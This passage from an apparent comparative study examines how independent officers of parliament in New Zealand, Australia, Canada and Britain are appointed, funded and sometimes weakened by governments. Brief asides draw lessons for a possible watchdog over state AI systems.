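The environment commissioner's post came out of a reorganisation of government. In 1972 New Zealand had set up a Commission for the Environment, without its own statute, to both advise and criticise the government. After the OECD pointed out the conflict between these roles, the Environment Act 1986 gave the advisory role to a new ministry and created a commissioner outside the executive to review how well the whole system worked.

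*A productive anomaly*, by Sharma, the office's former committee clerk, is the main account of the office. The commissioner can investigate almost anything that may harm the environment, examine how public authorities manage it, report on a bill or petition when members ask, and encourage people to prevent damage. The commissioner is appointed in the same way as the other officers. Beattie notes that the Officers of Parliament Committee must therefore invite the Minister for the Environment to take part in the recruitment, even though the commissioner will spend years criticising that minister's policies.

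The Act lets the commissioner compel people to supply information. Jan Wright, the third commissioner, used this power on Solid Energy, a state-owned coal company that was planning to develop lignite, a particularly dirty form of coal. She required it to disclose what methods it had considered for limiting the environmental harm, whether they were technically feasible and what they would cost. Outsiders could not have judged the company's plans without this information.

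But the commissioner cannot order anyone to stop or change a project. The law does not require anyone to reply to the commissioner's recommendations, whereas an Ombudsman can at least ask a department what it intends to do. In 2008 the House tried to address this by automatically sending each report to a select committee. If the committee makes its own recommendations, the government must answer within 90 days.

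The change had little effect at first. Of the first seven reports under the new rule, four were still before committees when Sharma wrote, some of them after as long as eighteen months. Two had received brief standard replies. On the remaining report, a committee recommended only that the House take note.

### One success and one failure

In July 2017 Wright published *Stepping stones to Paris and beyond*, which recommended a climate law modelled on Britain's, with binding limits on emissions and an independent body to advise on them. Parliament enacted both in 2019, with support from government and opposition. Campaigners had also been calling for such a law, and Labour, which took office a few months after the report, had promised one. But Wright gave members a detailed design from a non-partisan source.

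A member drew on her investigation of smart electricity meters for a bill, but the House voted the bill down at its first reading, before a committee could examine it. No government had adopted the proposal. A commissioner's influence seems to depend heavily on whether a party that can win votes in the House already wants something similar.

Counting successes is also difficult, as it is for the British audit office. The commissioner sets yearly targets for the share of recommendations that public bodies adopt, and missed them in 2009/10. Wright warned that an office could improve its score by recommending only what was easy, or by claiming credit for changes that would have happened anyway.

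### Should the post belong to Parliament?

The environment commissioner probably should not be an officer of Parliament by the standards Parliament has applied since 1989. In 2000 a select committee refused to make a proposed commissioner for children an officer because the job involved advocacy, and the committee held that an officer must be seen to be impartial. Four years later it turned down the Retirement Commissioner, whose work was largely education. The environment commissioner's work includes both advocacy and education. The arrangement may also be unfair to other subjects, such as health and justice, which have no equivalent officer. A government creating the post today would probably make it a Crown entity.

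Defenders reply that the environment is unusual. Wright argued that the real trade-off is "between the short term and the long term", and elected politicians have good reasons to favour the short term. Another writer whom Sharma cites thought the environment needed an independent guardian because the subject was so complex and so vulnerable to lobbying.

These are good reasons to have an independent commissioner, but they do not show why the commissioner should be an officer of Parliament. Champions of other long-term causes could make the same arguments. A better, practical defence is that the status keeps ministers from controlling the commissioner's budget and gives the commissioner direct access to select committees. Sharma thinks the debate has little practical importance, because abolishing the post would be unpopular, and is more concerned that members neglect it. Over ten years, the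 responsible committee used four of its twenty opportunities to review the office's spending or performance in depth.

### Expertise, narrow mandates and survival

The Wanganui commissioners knew much less about the computer than the people they were checking. When Laking asked whether someone could falsify the log, officials told him it was impossible without physically damaging or mislabelling the tape. He reported their answer and apparently had no technical staff to test it. Even routine printouts of a citizen's file relied on the expertise of the departments that used the computer. A commissioner for a state AI system would face the same difficulty unless the office could employ people able to test the system.

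The environment commissioner had 17 staff and about $2.7 million a year when Sharma wrote, and so chose a few subjects to study closely. The first commissioner, Helen Hughes, had handled many local disputes, but her successors gradually shifted to broader studies. The freedom to choose subjects makes the office's success depend on one person's judgment, but it also keeps a small staff from being overloaded.

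A large compulsory task would have threatened that freedom. Around 2008 the Minister for the Environment asked Wright how her office might take part in regular national reporting on the environment. The ministry had used 28 of its own people and more than 200 others for its 2007 report, and critics had accused ministers of interfering with it, so an independent author was attractive. But Sharma feared that collecting data would crowd out investigations. Under the Environmental Reporting Act 2015, the ministry and the government statistician write the reports, and the commissioner may comment on them.

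The wording of the two mandates also affected how long they stayed relevant. The 1989 amendment defined the Wanganui system as the mainframe computers and memory devices "at Wanganui", so the Act did not cover the same records if they were moved to a computer elsewhere. The Environment Act refers to environmental harm from any cause, and commissioners have moved from local disputes to biofuels and climate law without needing a new statute. A law that defined an AI commissioner's remit by a particular model or data centre would risk becoming outdated as the Wanganui Act did.

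## Australia: an officer of Parliament who depends on ministers for money

Australia's federal Auditor-General is an officer of Parliament with a ten-year term and wide powers to obtain documents, and a parliamentary committee can veto the government's choice for the post. But ministers decide how much money the office gets. In October 2020, nine months after an audit embarrassed the government over grants to sports clubs, the budget reduced funding for performance audits. Opposition members called this revenge, though the evidence for that is fairly weak. The office has usually run at a loss since then, and in 2026 it was still asking for more money.

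### A title with no implied powers

Parliament created the post of auditor-general in 1901, in the fourth law it passed. The *Auditor-General Act 1997* now governs it. Section 8 makes the auditor "an independent officer of the Parliament", but the title gives the auditor no implied functions, powers, rights or immunities, and gives Parliament no implied powers over the auditor. These must come from other provisions.

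This protects the auditor from a committee that might otherwise claim the right to give its officer orders. It also means that an auditor who is short of money cannot argue that Parliament should fund its own officer. The committee once recommended that, because of the auditor's standing, it should review any substantial change to the role beforehand. Ministers replied in the Australian Government's *Government Response* that they "would not object" to the auditor consulting the committee, and that the auditor's powers were those in the Act.

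### Appointment and removal

The Prime Minister proposes a candidate to the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, whose members come from both houses. The Governor-General can appoint the candidate only if the committee approves. Party leaders in Canada have no such veto. In Britain, a committee chair from the opposition must agree to the appointment, but the chair of Australia's committee usually comes from the governing party. The current chair, Josh Burns, belongs to the governing Labor Party.

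Caralee McLiesh became Auditor-General in late 2024 for a ten-year term that cannot be renewed. Bankruptcy would lead to her automatic removal. Otherwise, both houses of Parliament would have to ask the Governor-General to remove her, in the same session and on the ground of misbehaviour or incapacity. Neither Britain nor New Zealand requires both votes in two houses and stated grounds, so Australia protects its auditor from removal better than either. An independent tribunal sets her salary, which does not need a yearly vote.

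The appointment process is weakest when the office is vacant, because the Act lets the Prime Minister appoint an acting Auditor-General without the committee's approval.

The committee must also approve the Independent Auditor, a part-time official who audits the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which employs the Auditor-General's staff. The Independent Auditor can examine whether the office's accounts are right and how well it runs. In September 2020, a month before the disputed budget, *Performance Audit of Internal Budgeting and Forecasting Processes and Practices* (Hoggett, 2020) reported on how the ANAO planned its own spending.

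### Choosing audits and getting documents

Nobody can direct the Auditor-General on whether or how to conduct an audit, or on which subject to put first. The auditor must consider the priorities that the committee sets on Parliament's behalf but need not follow them. The auditor can also report to Parliament on any matter at any time, and the committee must review all of the auditor's reports. In 2022–23 the committee met 29 times and held 18 public hearings, according to the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit (2023).

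The auditor's freedom has one large exception. Some state-owned businesses, such as the postal service, are legally classed as "government business enterprises". The auditor checks their accounts but can conduct a performance audit of one only if the committee requests it. The auditor may ask for such a request, but the committee can decline. If a government put a frontier AI developer into a company of this kind, a committee controlled by government members could limit the auditor to checking its accounts.

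The auditor has broader powers over private contractors and can examine a firm that receives federal money for a federal purpose, but only its work for that purpose. Britain's auditor has no comparable general power.

The auditor also has a strong right of access. The auditor can order any person to hand over documents or answer questions on oath, and can enter premises occupied by the federal government, its companies or its contractors. Refusing is an offence with a fine of roughly A$10,000. People cannot refuse on the grounds of legal privilege or self-incrimination, although prosecutors generally cannot use their answers. These powers override secrecy provisions in other laws unless those laws expressly exclude them. The Act also overrides claims that disclosure would harm the public interest, the usual basis for withholding cabinet papers, so Kenneth Dye would have had a much better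 case over Petro-Canada in Australia.

Under section 37, the Attorney-General, who is a minister, can stop the auditor from publishing information by certifying that its release would be against the public interest, for instance because it would harm defence or reveal cabinet discussions. The auditor must then leave it out of the public report and may not give it to any member or committee of Parliament. The report has to state that information is missing and why, and the auditor may send a full version to the Prime Minister and other ministers. Ministers may therefore see the complete findings while Parliament gets a censored version, which is an odd result for an officer of Parliament. An Attorney-General used the power in 2018 over an audit of the Hawkei, an army vehicle. Regulations can also change how the Act applies to the intelligence agencies.

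Even without a certificate, getting evidence has become harder. Grant Hehir, McLiesh's predecessor, wrote in the Australian National Audit Office's 2021–22 annual report that agencies were treating more of their information as commercially confidential or giving it a higher security classification. He wanted Parliament to modernise the access powers. The committee had asked him how new technology was affecting the collection of evidence, which would be a pressing question for anyone auditing an AI system.

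### Who decides the budget

The ANAO sits in the Prime Minister's portfolio. Its staff are public servants, but only the auditor and those the auditor authorises can direct their audit work. Each year, if the committee asks, the auditor gives it draft estimates in time for it to make recommendations before the budget. The committee reports its view to both houses, but ministers may ignore it. Members cannot vote extra money themselves, because the constitution bars either house from passing spending that the Governor-General has not recommended on ministers' advice.

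The committee can influence the audit office's budget only through publicity, and has no real control over the amount, unlike the Public Accounts Commission in Britain or the Officers of Parliament Committee in New Zealand. The strongest legal protection begins after Parliament has voted the money. The Finance Minister cannot then use the usual powers over agencies to reduce the office's funds during the year, but can decide when to pay them.

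Ministers also apply an "efficiency dividend" to the office. This is a small percentage that the government cuts from almost every agency's running costs each year to make agencies look for savings. Inside Story (2020) cites a 2008 review that found the dividend hurts small agencies most. They have fewer activities to trim and rarely propose new programmes, which is how large departments win money back.

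### The sports grants audit

In August 2018 the government invited sports clubs to apply for money to improve their grounds and buildings. It received 2,056 applications for a total of $397 million. Sport Australia, a government agency, scored each one against published criteria, and the Minister for Sport, Bridget McKenzie, made the final choice. She approved 684 grants worth $100 million in three rounds. The last round came in April 2019, a month before a federal election.

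The audit began after a candidate from the governing Liberal Party, who was not a member of Parliament, presented a cheque to the Yankalilla Bowling Club for a project that received $127,373. Mark Dreyfus, the opposition's legal spokesman, asked Hehir, the Auditor-General, to investigate. Hehir did not have to agree, but he had his own reason to do so, because the ordinary federal rules on grants did not apply to Sport Australia.

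The Australian National Audit Office reported in January 2020 that the minister's office had run its own assessment alongside the official one. The minister's office had focused on "marginal" electorates that the governing Coalition held and "targeted" ones that it hoped to win. In the first round, 41 per cent of grants went to projects that were not on the list Sport Australia's board had endorsed. Projects that Sport Australia had not planned to recommend received 70 per cent of grants in the second round and 73 per cent in the third.

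A club would have needed a score of 74 out of 100 to get a grant if scores alone had determined the awards. The auditors found that 417 of the successful applications, or 61 per cent, had scored less than that. They also could not establish what legal authority the minister had to approve the grants.

The government replied on the Department of Health's website that no application assessed as ineligible had received money. The auditors had found the same, but the reply did not address the complaint that clubs with better scores had lost to clubs in places that mattered more to the government electorally. Sport Australia agreed to the three recommendations addressed to it. The Department of Finance only "noted" the fourth, which would have applied the federal grant rules whenever a minister decides who receives grants.

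McKenzie resigned in February. The formal reason was that she had not declared her membership of a gun club that received a grant. The head of the Prime Minister's department had found this in a separate inquiry.

### Was the cut revenge?

Before the October 2020 budget, Hehir wrote to the Prime Minister, Scott Morrison, asking for more money. The Australian Democrats, a minor party that campaigned on his behalf, put the request at $6.3 million for 2020–21, rising to $9.1 million by 2023–24. He did not get it, and the government instead cut $2.8 million from performance audits that year and planned smaller reductions later, according to The Canberra Times' *This is revenge for sports rorts audit office funding cut*.

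Media reports put the cut at $14 million, which matches the fall in the office's total resources in the Democrats' figures, from $112 million to $98 million. Josh Frydenberg, the Treasurer, said the departmental appropriation, the yearly vote for running costs, was only $600,000 lower. Total resources probably include unspent money from previous years, which would explain much of the gap. SmartyGrants' *Federal audit trail could go cold amid budget cuts* noted that the budget papers did not clearly state the larger figure.

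Julian Hill, the committee's Labor deputy chair, had "no doubt" that the government was taking revenge. Geoffrey Watson, a former counsel to the anti-corruption commission in New South Wales, thought the government was plainly trying to stifle the auditor. They had some grounds for suspicion. Weeks before the budget, the ANAO had again embarrassed the government by revealing that it had paid $30 million for land worth $3 million beside a planned airport. The reduction also fell on performance audits, which cause ministers the most trouble, while funding for financial audits stayed steady.

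But the office's money problems began before the sports audit. Inside Story counted the 2020 cut as the tenth in ten years. The Canberra Times reported in *Fears audit office budget cuts will mean less scrutiny* that the ANAO had lost $4.8 million in 2018–19. Its revenue from the government had already fallen from $70 million to $69.2 million by 2020, according to Global Government Forum's *Australia’s auditor general calls for more funding as number of investigations drop*. The 2020 budget also reduced funding for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the information commissioner and two other bodies that had nothing to do with the sports grants. Both major parties had used the efficiency dividend in office.

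Long neglect explains the cut better than revenge does. But ministers knew the office was in trouble and chose not to help despite a letter asking them to, and the procedure did not require them to explain why. When members asked Morrison about it, he said he would consider the office's resources after a ten-yearly review of the 1997 Act. A government that wanted to punish its auditor could have done the same things and given the same answer.

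### Fewer audits

The ANAO completed 48 performance audits in 2018–19 and 42 the year after, against a target of 48, so the number was already falling before the disputed budget. Hehir told the committee that it would drop to 36 by 2024–25, and that some agencies might go 20 years between audits if the cuts continued. In The Canberra Times' *Budget cuts to audit office reduce pressure on govt agencies auditor says*, he also said that agencies often start fixing their problems as soon as he announces an audit, and that they would have less reason to if they thought an audit unlikely.

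He also pointed out that a routine check of accounts had revealed the land purchase. He had then been able to start a performance audit quickly, which would be difficult for an office doing a quarter fewer audits. Over ten years, the office's funding had fallen by more than half as a share of government spending.

His forecast of 36 assumed that nothing would change, but the next budget, for 2021–22, gave the office more money before the review of the Act had finished. The ANAO produced 40 performance audits that year and expected to be back at 48 by 2024–25. The extra money is further evidence against a lasting vendetta and suggests that the public row worked.

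It did not fix the underlying problem. In the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *Budget Day Statement* (2026), issued on 12 May before the Treasurer delivered the budget, Burns reported that the ANAO had lost an average of about $5 million a year over five years and expected to lose $4 million in 2025–26. The office had four requests:

- a protected increase of $10.5 million a year;
- funding for performance audits that grows with government spending, which had risen more than twice as fast over a decade;
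- an exemption from the efficiency dividend, without which its yearly base would have been $10.3 million higher if the exemption had begun ten years earlier;
- the right to keep about $15.9 million a year in audit fees, which now go to the Treasury.

The committee's priority was the increase, but it also backed the growth formula and the exemption. It had reasonable doubts about letting the office keep fees, which might lead it to charge too much or prefer audits that paid. The statement is striking because a Labor chair was telling a Labor government that its auditor could not do the job properly. Hill had made the same complaint about the Coalition six years before.

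### The review of the Act

The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit began its review in September 2020, a month before the disputed budget, and finished in March 2022, days before an election ended that Parliament. Its *Report 491 Review of the Auditor-General Act 1997* (2022) made 27 recommendations, six of them addressed to the ANAO. The report covered the office's resources, the section 37 certificates, and the proposal to turn the ANAO into a parliamentary department.

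Hehir had asked for that last change. A parliamentary department belongs to the legislature and answers to the Speaker and the President of the Senate. He argued in The Canberra Times' *Why the audit office wants to move away from the PM's department* that the move would make it clearer whom the office worked for. Hill agreed, saying that the Auditor-General "should not live in the Prime Minister's portfolio".

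Labor won the election in May 2022, and Hill became chair of the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit. Even so, in January 2026 the committee's *Government Response* page for the report listed two replies from the ANAO and none from the government. The October 2023 version of the Act still contained section 37 and made the auditor's staff ordinary public servants. Governments had answered earlier reviews more promptly. They accepted four of the five recommendations from one in 2001, and another led to amendments in 2011.

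Even small changes have stalled. The auditor needs the Finance Minister's approval to audit agencies' yearly statements of what they have achieved. Hill complained that the committee had twice recommended removing this requirement and the previous government had done nothing, according to Government Career's *Minister shift suggested*. By then he was asking a minister from his own party to remove it.

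Becoming a parliamentary department would probably not solve the money problem. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office, which costs policies for members, is already one, and Hehir described it as the more developed model. Yet Burns's statement shows that the office was also running losses. It wanted ten more staff on top of its 44 because its average time to cost a policy had grown from 15 days to 24. Its election-year funding of $500,000 had not changed since 2012.

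### Federal watchdogs without the title

Most federal watchdogs are not officers of Parliament. The test in *Independent Officers of Parliament* is whether the office works on behalf of the parliament instead of the executive. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, for example, fails this test because the office is within the executive. The government chooses the Ombudsman without needing a committee's approval. Terms last up to seven years and can be renewed, so an Ombudsman who wants another term has to think about the ministers who will decide.

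The Auditor-General's reports go straight to both houses, but if an agency ignores the Ombudsman's recommendation, the Ombudsman can take the matter to the Prime Minister and then to Parliament. The Ombudsman cannot investigate a minister's own decisions but, like the Auditor-General, can be removed only after an address from both houses. Even without the title of officer of Parliament, the Ombudsman has taken on large subjects, including Robodebt, the automated scheme that unlawfully raised debts against welfare recipients.

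The title of officer of Parliament makes less difference to funding than one might expect, since the 2020 budget cut funding for both offices. The auditor at least has a committee that must publish a view on the office's estimates.

Some watchdogs have particular protections without being officers of Parliament. For example, the government needs a parliamentary committee's approval to appoint the commissioner of the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which opened in 2023. For appointments, then, the protection comes from giving someone outside the government a veto.

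### States and the Australian Capital Territory

The states protect their auditors to different degrees. *Independent Officers and Oversight Committees* (Murphy 2013), written by Western Australia's auditor, describes a 2006 state law that made him an independent officer of Parliament with complete discretion, much like the federal auditor. New South Wales has exempted its auditor from the efficiency dividend. Victoria wrote its auditor's independence into the state constitution after a government weakened the office in the 1990s. But South Australia's auditor, Andrew Richardson, said in 2022 that an order to save $1.49 million over four years had put his independence at risk, the APS Academy reports.

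The Australian Capital Territory, which contains Canberra and has its own small parliament, the Legislative Assembly, goes further than the federal government in several respects. Since 2014 its Auditor-General, its Ombudsman and the members of its Electoral Commission have been officers of the Assembly, and the territory later added an Integrity Commissioner. The Speaker appoints them after consulting party leaders and the relevant committee, so no minister picks the candidate. When the scheme began, the Commonwealth Ombudsman also served as the territory's Ombudsman and was an officer of the Assembly in that role, despite not being an officer of the federal Parliament when investigating federal officials.

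The territory also handles budgets differently. The Speaker consults the committee and recommends to the Treasurer a sum for each office. The Treasurer can propose less, but must then give the Assembly a statement of reasons, whereas the federal Treasurer gave his reasons in a television interview in 2020. The territory elects its members by proportional representation, so the governing party seldom has a majority and the other members can often outvote it.

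## When governments with a majority act against their watchdogs

The laws that protect officers of parliament restrain ministers much more than they restrain a majority in the legislature. Between 1997 and 2026, governments in Victoria, Ontario, Nova Scotia, Alberta and Britain each used, or tried to use, a majority against a watchdog that was supposed to be independent of them. Only Nova Scotia's government backed down before anything changed. Victoria's government lost office two years after its change, and its successor reversed the change and wrote the auditor's protection into the state constitution.

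### Victoria takes away its auditor's staff

In early 1997 Victoria's Auditor-General, Ches Baragwanath, had his own staff and decided how to carry out his audits. On 24 April the premier, Jeff Kennett, accepted a review panel's plan to put audit work out to tender among private accounting firms. The day before, Baragwanath had published a stinging report on possible corruption in the ambulance system, as Burville (1997) pointed out in *Pulling the watchdog's teeth*, an article for a left-wing weekly. That report cannot explain the plan, because the panel had obviously started work before it came out. But Kennett's government had been irritated by its auditor for years, as Happell (2026) recounts in *In the Public Interest*, a history that the audit office published.

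More than 1,000 people came to a protest meeting in May, but Kennett's coalition controlled both houses, and Parliament passed the Audit (Amendment) Act that December. The government presented it as a way to bring competition into auditing. The Auditor-General remained responsible for the audits but now had to appoint outside "authorised persons" to help with them, after what the *Report on Ministerial Portfolios* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 1998) calls "a process of contestability". The government also set up its own business, Audit Victoria, to bid for the work.

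Des Pearson (2017), a later Auditor-General, describes the main objection, that auditors who had to keep tendering for public work would hesitate to criticise the government. Accounting firms also sell other services to departments, which gives them a second reason to avoid criticising it.

The same Act made the Auditor-General an independent officer of Parliament for the first time. Kennett told the lower house that this would enshrine Parliament as the auditor's "principal client". According to the Public Accounts and Estimates Committee's *Report on a legislative framework for independent officers of Parliament* (2006), the change did bring one benefit, which was to move the office's budget from the premier's department to Parliament's own spending bill. But Wayne Cameron, Baragwanath's successor, told the committee that the title alone had done little to make him more independent. Warwick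 Funnell, an accounting scholar cited in *Independent Officers of Parliament*, had argued in 1996 that a government gains a good deal from an auditor who merely looks independent, and Victoria's Act fits his argument well.

Labor campaigned in the 1999 election on restoring the independence of the state's watchdogs. According to the *Brief History of Bracks Labor Government* (2002), the coalition won 43 seats on 18 September, Labor 41 and independents three. One seat was undecided because its member had died on polling day. Labor later won that seat, and the independents, who also wanted the auditor's powers restored, let Steve Bracks form a government in October.

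From 1 January 2000 the Auditor-General could again choose between his own staff and contractors. Labor had no majority in either house, so Kennett's old coalition must have let the reversal pass the upper house. Putting the office back together was harder than changing the law. Happell reports that the merged office had too many staff and made some redundant, and one employee remembered that morale "was just terrible". An external review in 2002 praised the reintegration, so the disruption lasted about five years from the first announcement.

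### Ontario abolishes three offices

Ontario's Progressive Conservatives won 76 of the 124 seats in the province's single-chamber legislature in June 2018. That November they announced in their autumn financial statement that they would close three independent offices: the Environmental Commissioner, the French Language Services Commissioner and the Provincial Advocate for Children and Youth. The change was part of a long bill that also covered many other subjects and became law on 6 December, three weeks after the announcement.

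The law had given these officers fixed terms. The government could remove the Environmental Commissioner, for instance, only for cause and at the legislature's request. Abolishing the post let the government avoid having to show cause. A few weeks earlier, the commissioner, Dianne Saxe, had criticised its decision to cancel Ontario's carbon market.

Ministers argued that the change would save money and remove duplication, and that larger offices would continue the work. Part of the work did continue. The Auditor General took over environmental reporting, and the Ombudsman took over French-language complaints and investigations into children's services. Both are officers of the legislature, so ministers did not gain control of the work. But nobody took over the children's advocate's job of speaking up for young people in state care. Environmental reporting and French-language complaints also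 had to compete for attention with the many other duties of their new offices.

Franco-Ontarians protested loudly, partly because the government had also cancelled a planned French-language university. The government then agreed that the Ombudsman's office would include a French Language Services Commissioner, but without an independent office. Amanda Simard, a government member from a largely French-speaking district, left the party anyway. The government made no similar concession over the children's advocate. The young people he represented were mostly too young to vote, which was a large part of the reason for having an advocate.

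### Nova Scotia proposes dismissal without cause

Nova Scotia's law appeared to protect its auditor general, Kim Adair, better than most because dismissing her required just cause and the support of two-thirds of the legislature. In February 2025 Tim Houston's Progressive Conservative government introduced a bill that kept the two-thirds vote but dropped the need for cause, the radio station CJME reported. The bill would also have let the government withhold her reports on grounds such as the public interest.

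By then, the two-thirds rule gave the auditor little protection. Houston's party had won 43 of the 55 seats in the November 2024 election, and a two-thirds vote required only 37. Without the requirement for cause, the governing party could have dismissed the auditor on its own.

Houston said that Nova Scotia was following Manitoba and Alberta and that their laws were similar. A former Alberta auditor general disagreed, as did Paul Thomas, the Manitoba political scientist whose measures of independence Ferguson uses. Thomas called the comparison "erroneous or at the least misleading", CJME reported. Manitoba's auditor serves ten years during "good behaviour", which in Thomas's view gives the same protection as a requirement for just cause. Manitoba's law also does not require the auditor to send reports to the cabinet in advance, and it does not allow the government to withhold them.

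Adair publicly asked the government to withdraw the amendments. Houston met her on 24 February and dropped them the same day, less than a week after introducing the bill. CKPG Today's *N.S. premier retreats on bill that allowed firing of auditor general* (2025) quotes him as saying he had "nothing but respect" for her. Haligonia's *Public concern prompts Premier Houston to drop Auditor General law changes* reports that he said the changes had come from a review of best practice across Canada and that he had never meant to alter her role. The amendments included a power to suppress her reports, which would seem to have changed her role.

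The power to withhold reports was arguably the more dangerous half of the bill. A dismissal is public, and the government would have had to defend it in a debate. But if it had withheld a report, outsiders might never have learned what the auditor had found. An inspector of a hazardous AI system might need to give urgent warnings, so blocking the inspector's reports could matter more than dismissing the inspector.

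### Alberta declines to renew

Doug Wylie, Alberta's auditor general, was investigating how the province bought health services as his eight-year term neared its end. A former head of Alberta Health Services had alleged corruption in contracts worth many millions of dollars. The allegations have not been proven in court, and the government denies wrongdoing. A report it commissioned found no evidence that Premier Danielle Smith or her ministers had interfered wrongfully. Global News reported that Wylie offered to stay for two more years to finish the work.

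The decision lay with a legislative committee on which the governing United Conservative Party (UCP) held six seats and the opposition four, according to the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Standing Committee on Legislative Offices* (2025). On 3 November 2025 the UCP members used their majority to start looking for a replacement. In a statement, *Committee begins open competition for next Auditor General* (2025), the UCP Government Caucus called an open competition at the end of a term "standard practice".

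Phil Peters took over in spring 2026. In July he expected to complete the investigation by the end of the year (Johnson 2026, *Alberta auditor expects to complete health-contract investigation by end of year*), but by 17 November he would no longer commit to a date (Johnson 2026, *Alberta's auditor general can't commit to timeline on health-care contracts probe*). The change of auditor did not end the investigation but may have slowed it, although Wylie himself had thought he might need until 2028.

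Six days later the same committee heard that Diane McLeod, the privacy commissioner, had applied for a second term. The UCP majority again voted to recruit someone else before her term ends in summer 2027. The committee's chair, Brandon Lunty, who is also the government's whip, thanked her but did not explain the decision in detail, according to *Alberta to begin search for new privacy commissioner* (Farrell, 2026).

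*A Violation of Norms* (Osenton 2026), a magazine feature, had already accused the UCP of purging the province's watchdogs. The party did abolish the post of Election Commissioner in 2019 while the holder, Lorne Gibson, was investigating its leadership contest. But "purge" is a strong word for the later cases. Wylie served his full term, McLeod will probably serve hers, and neither had a right to another.

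Because the committee could have extended the auditor's term, observers could read its refusal as punishment. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General might also have to leave in the middle of a sensitive audit, but nobody could suspect ministers of having ended the term, because nobody can extend it. A single fixed term would have protected Alberta's government from suspicion and its auditor from pressure.

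### Britain gives the Electoral Commission a statement of priorities

Britain's Electoral Commission regulates political parties' money and oversees how officials run elections. It is not usually counted among the officers of parliament, but an Act of 2000 made it independent of ministers and answerable to the Speaker's committee. That committee declined to reappoint Sir John Holmes in 2021. The Elections Act 2022 let ministers write a "strategy and policy statement" for the commission, setting out the government's priorities. The commission must "have regard to" the statement, and the Speaker's committee may examine whether it has done so.

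Boris Johnson's government said that this would make the commission more accountable to Parliament, since both houses would have to approve each statement. It also stressed that a duty to have regard to guidance is not a duty to obey it. This is correct in law, since a public body can depart from such guidance after considering it properly, if it has good reasons. However, the politicians issuing the guidance compete in the elections that the commission oversees, and the commission could face awkward questions whenever it chose its own priorities. In February 2022, nearly all the commissioners signed a letter asking ministers to drop the plan.

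That April the House of Lords voted to take the power out of the bill. The Commons, where the Conservatives had a large majority, put it back, and the Lords gave way. The bill became law on 28 April. The government took almost two years to use its new power. After a consultation and some critical committee reports, both houses approved the first statement in early 2024.

### Six methods and what stopped them

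These governments used five methods, and the funding disputes in Canada and Australia add a sixth.

| Method | Case | What the government needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | Victoria, 1997 | An Act, through two houses | Reversed after the 1999 election |
| Abolition | Ontario, 2018 | An Act, through one house | Went ahead, with a concession on French services |
| Easier dismissal and power to withhold reports | Nova Scotia, 2025 | An Act, through one house | Withdrawn in under a week |
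| Non-renewal | Alberta, 2025–2026 | A majority on one committee | Went ahead twice |
| Ministerial guidance | Britain, 2022 | An Act, then approval of each statement | Went ahead |
| Budget | Australia, 2020 | A decision by ministers in the budget | Partly reversed the next year |

The methods that required a new law attracted the most opposition, because people can read a bill and have a date by which they must object. A government can decline to renew a watchdog's appointment or cut its budget without a bill, and can give an ordinary reason for either. A former Australian Auditor-General, quoted in *Independent Officers of Parliament*, said ministers can "slowly and insidiously poison independence" in ways that are hard to prove.

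Public anger stopped only Houston's plan outright. He had little to lose by retreating, since the amendments were a small part of a larger bill and saved no money. Adair also objected immediately and plainly. Kennett faced a months-long campaign, but he was committed to competition in public services generally and had a majority in both houses. In Ontario, the group that won a concession could threaten the government's seats. Officers whose work matters to organised voters are probably safer than those who protect prisoners, children or future generations, whatever their legal protections.

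Elections are an unreliable safeguard, even though the Victorian election undid a restructuring. Voters had many other reasons to turn against Kennett, and the issue of the auditor became decisive only because the result was so close that three independents could set terms for their support. If the coalition had won two or three more seats, the 1997 system would probably have survived.

Second chambers gave less protection than one might expect. The governing coalition had a majority in Victoria's upper house, which passed the 1997 Act. The government did not control the House of Lords, which voted against the British power, but its members are unelected and usually yield when the Commons insists. An elected upper house that the government does not control would be a better safeguard. Nova Scotia's supermajority rule failed because one party had enough seats to meet it alone. A rule requiring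 support from at least one other party would have worked. Britain does roughly this by giving the opposition chair of the Public Accounts Committee a veto over the auditor's appointment.

None of these legislatures as a whole defended its officer against the government. Auditors at an international conference in 2004 had generally agreed that most legislatures were too weak to protect them.

### Protection that a majority cannot repeal

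An ordinary statute can stop a minister from sacking an auditor without cause, but the legislature can change that statute. In the British tradition, one parliament cannot bind the next, so a later majority can repeal the protection by the same simple vote that passed it.

Even an Australian state's constitution is by default an ordinary Act. Taylor (2016), in *Victoria's Parliament and Constitution*, explains that a state parliament can change most of its constitution by a simple majority, whereas only a referendum can change the federal constitution. To protect a provision from a simple majority, a parliament has to entrench it by adding a further requirement, such as a referendum or a three-fifths vote.

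Labor won both houses of Victoria's parliament in 2002, and in April 2003 it used its majority to pass an Act protecting the Auditor-General in the state constitution. The constitution now covers the auditor's appointment, seven-year term, pay, suspension and dismissal, as well as the auditor's "complete discretion" over the work. To change any of these provisions, both houses must pass a bill and a majority of voters must then approve it in a referendum. The same Act made the Ombudsman and the Electoral Commissioner officers of Parliament, but the constitution protects fewer of their conditions of office.

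A government in Kennett's position would now have to campaign publicly for the right to weaken its auditor, which few would care to do. But the protection may be less solid than it looks. Taylor sets out two conditions that an entrenched provision has to meet:

- it must concern the constitution, powers or procedure of the state parliament;
- the extra requirement must be a referendum or a genuine rule about how parliament passes laws, not a disguised limit on what it can decide.

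Taylor argues that several of the 2003 provisions fail this test, including one that required a three-fifths vote to privatise water services. A court would ignore such a provision. The auditor's clauses meet the second condition, because they require a referendum. It is less clear whether they meet the first, since an auditor who works for Parliament is not obviously part of its constitution, powers or procedure. Nobody has had to settle the question, because members have never considered a bill that needed a referendum, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Amending the Victorian Constitution*.

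Taylor also criticises how Labor entrenched these provisions. The government required future parliaments to hold a referendum before changing them but did not hold one itself, although its own advisory commission on reform had suggested asking voters first. Labor argued that the Kennett years had shown the need for safeguards that a temporary majority could not override. That is a fair argument for protecting the auditor, but the government also entrenched details such as the number of members in each house.

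Much of what an auditor needs is not protected by the entrenched clauses. In *Strengthening audit independence* (2026), a discussion paper from May, the Victorian Auditor-General's Office objects that ministers still decide its budget. The government has also obtained legal advice that the auditor cannot compel departments to hand over legally privileged papers. Only Parliament can dismiss the auditor, but the cabinet can suspend one while Parliament is not sitting, and the office wants the law to specify the grounds for suspension. A government that wanted a weaker auditor could keep the budget low and claim privilege often, without needing a referendum.

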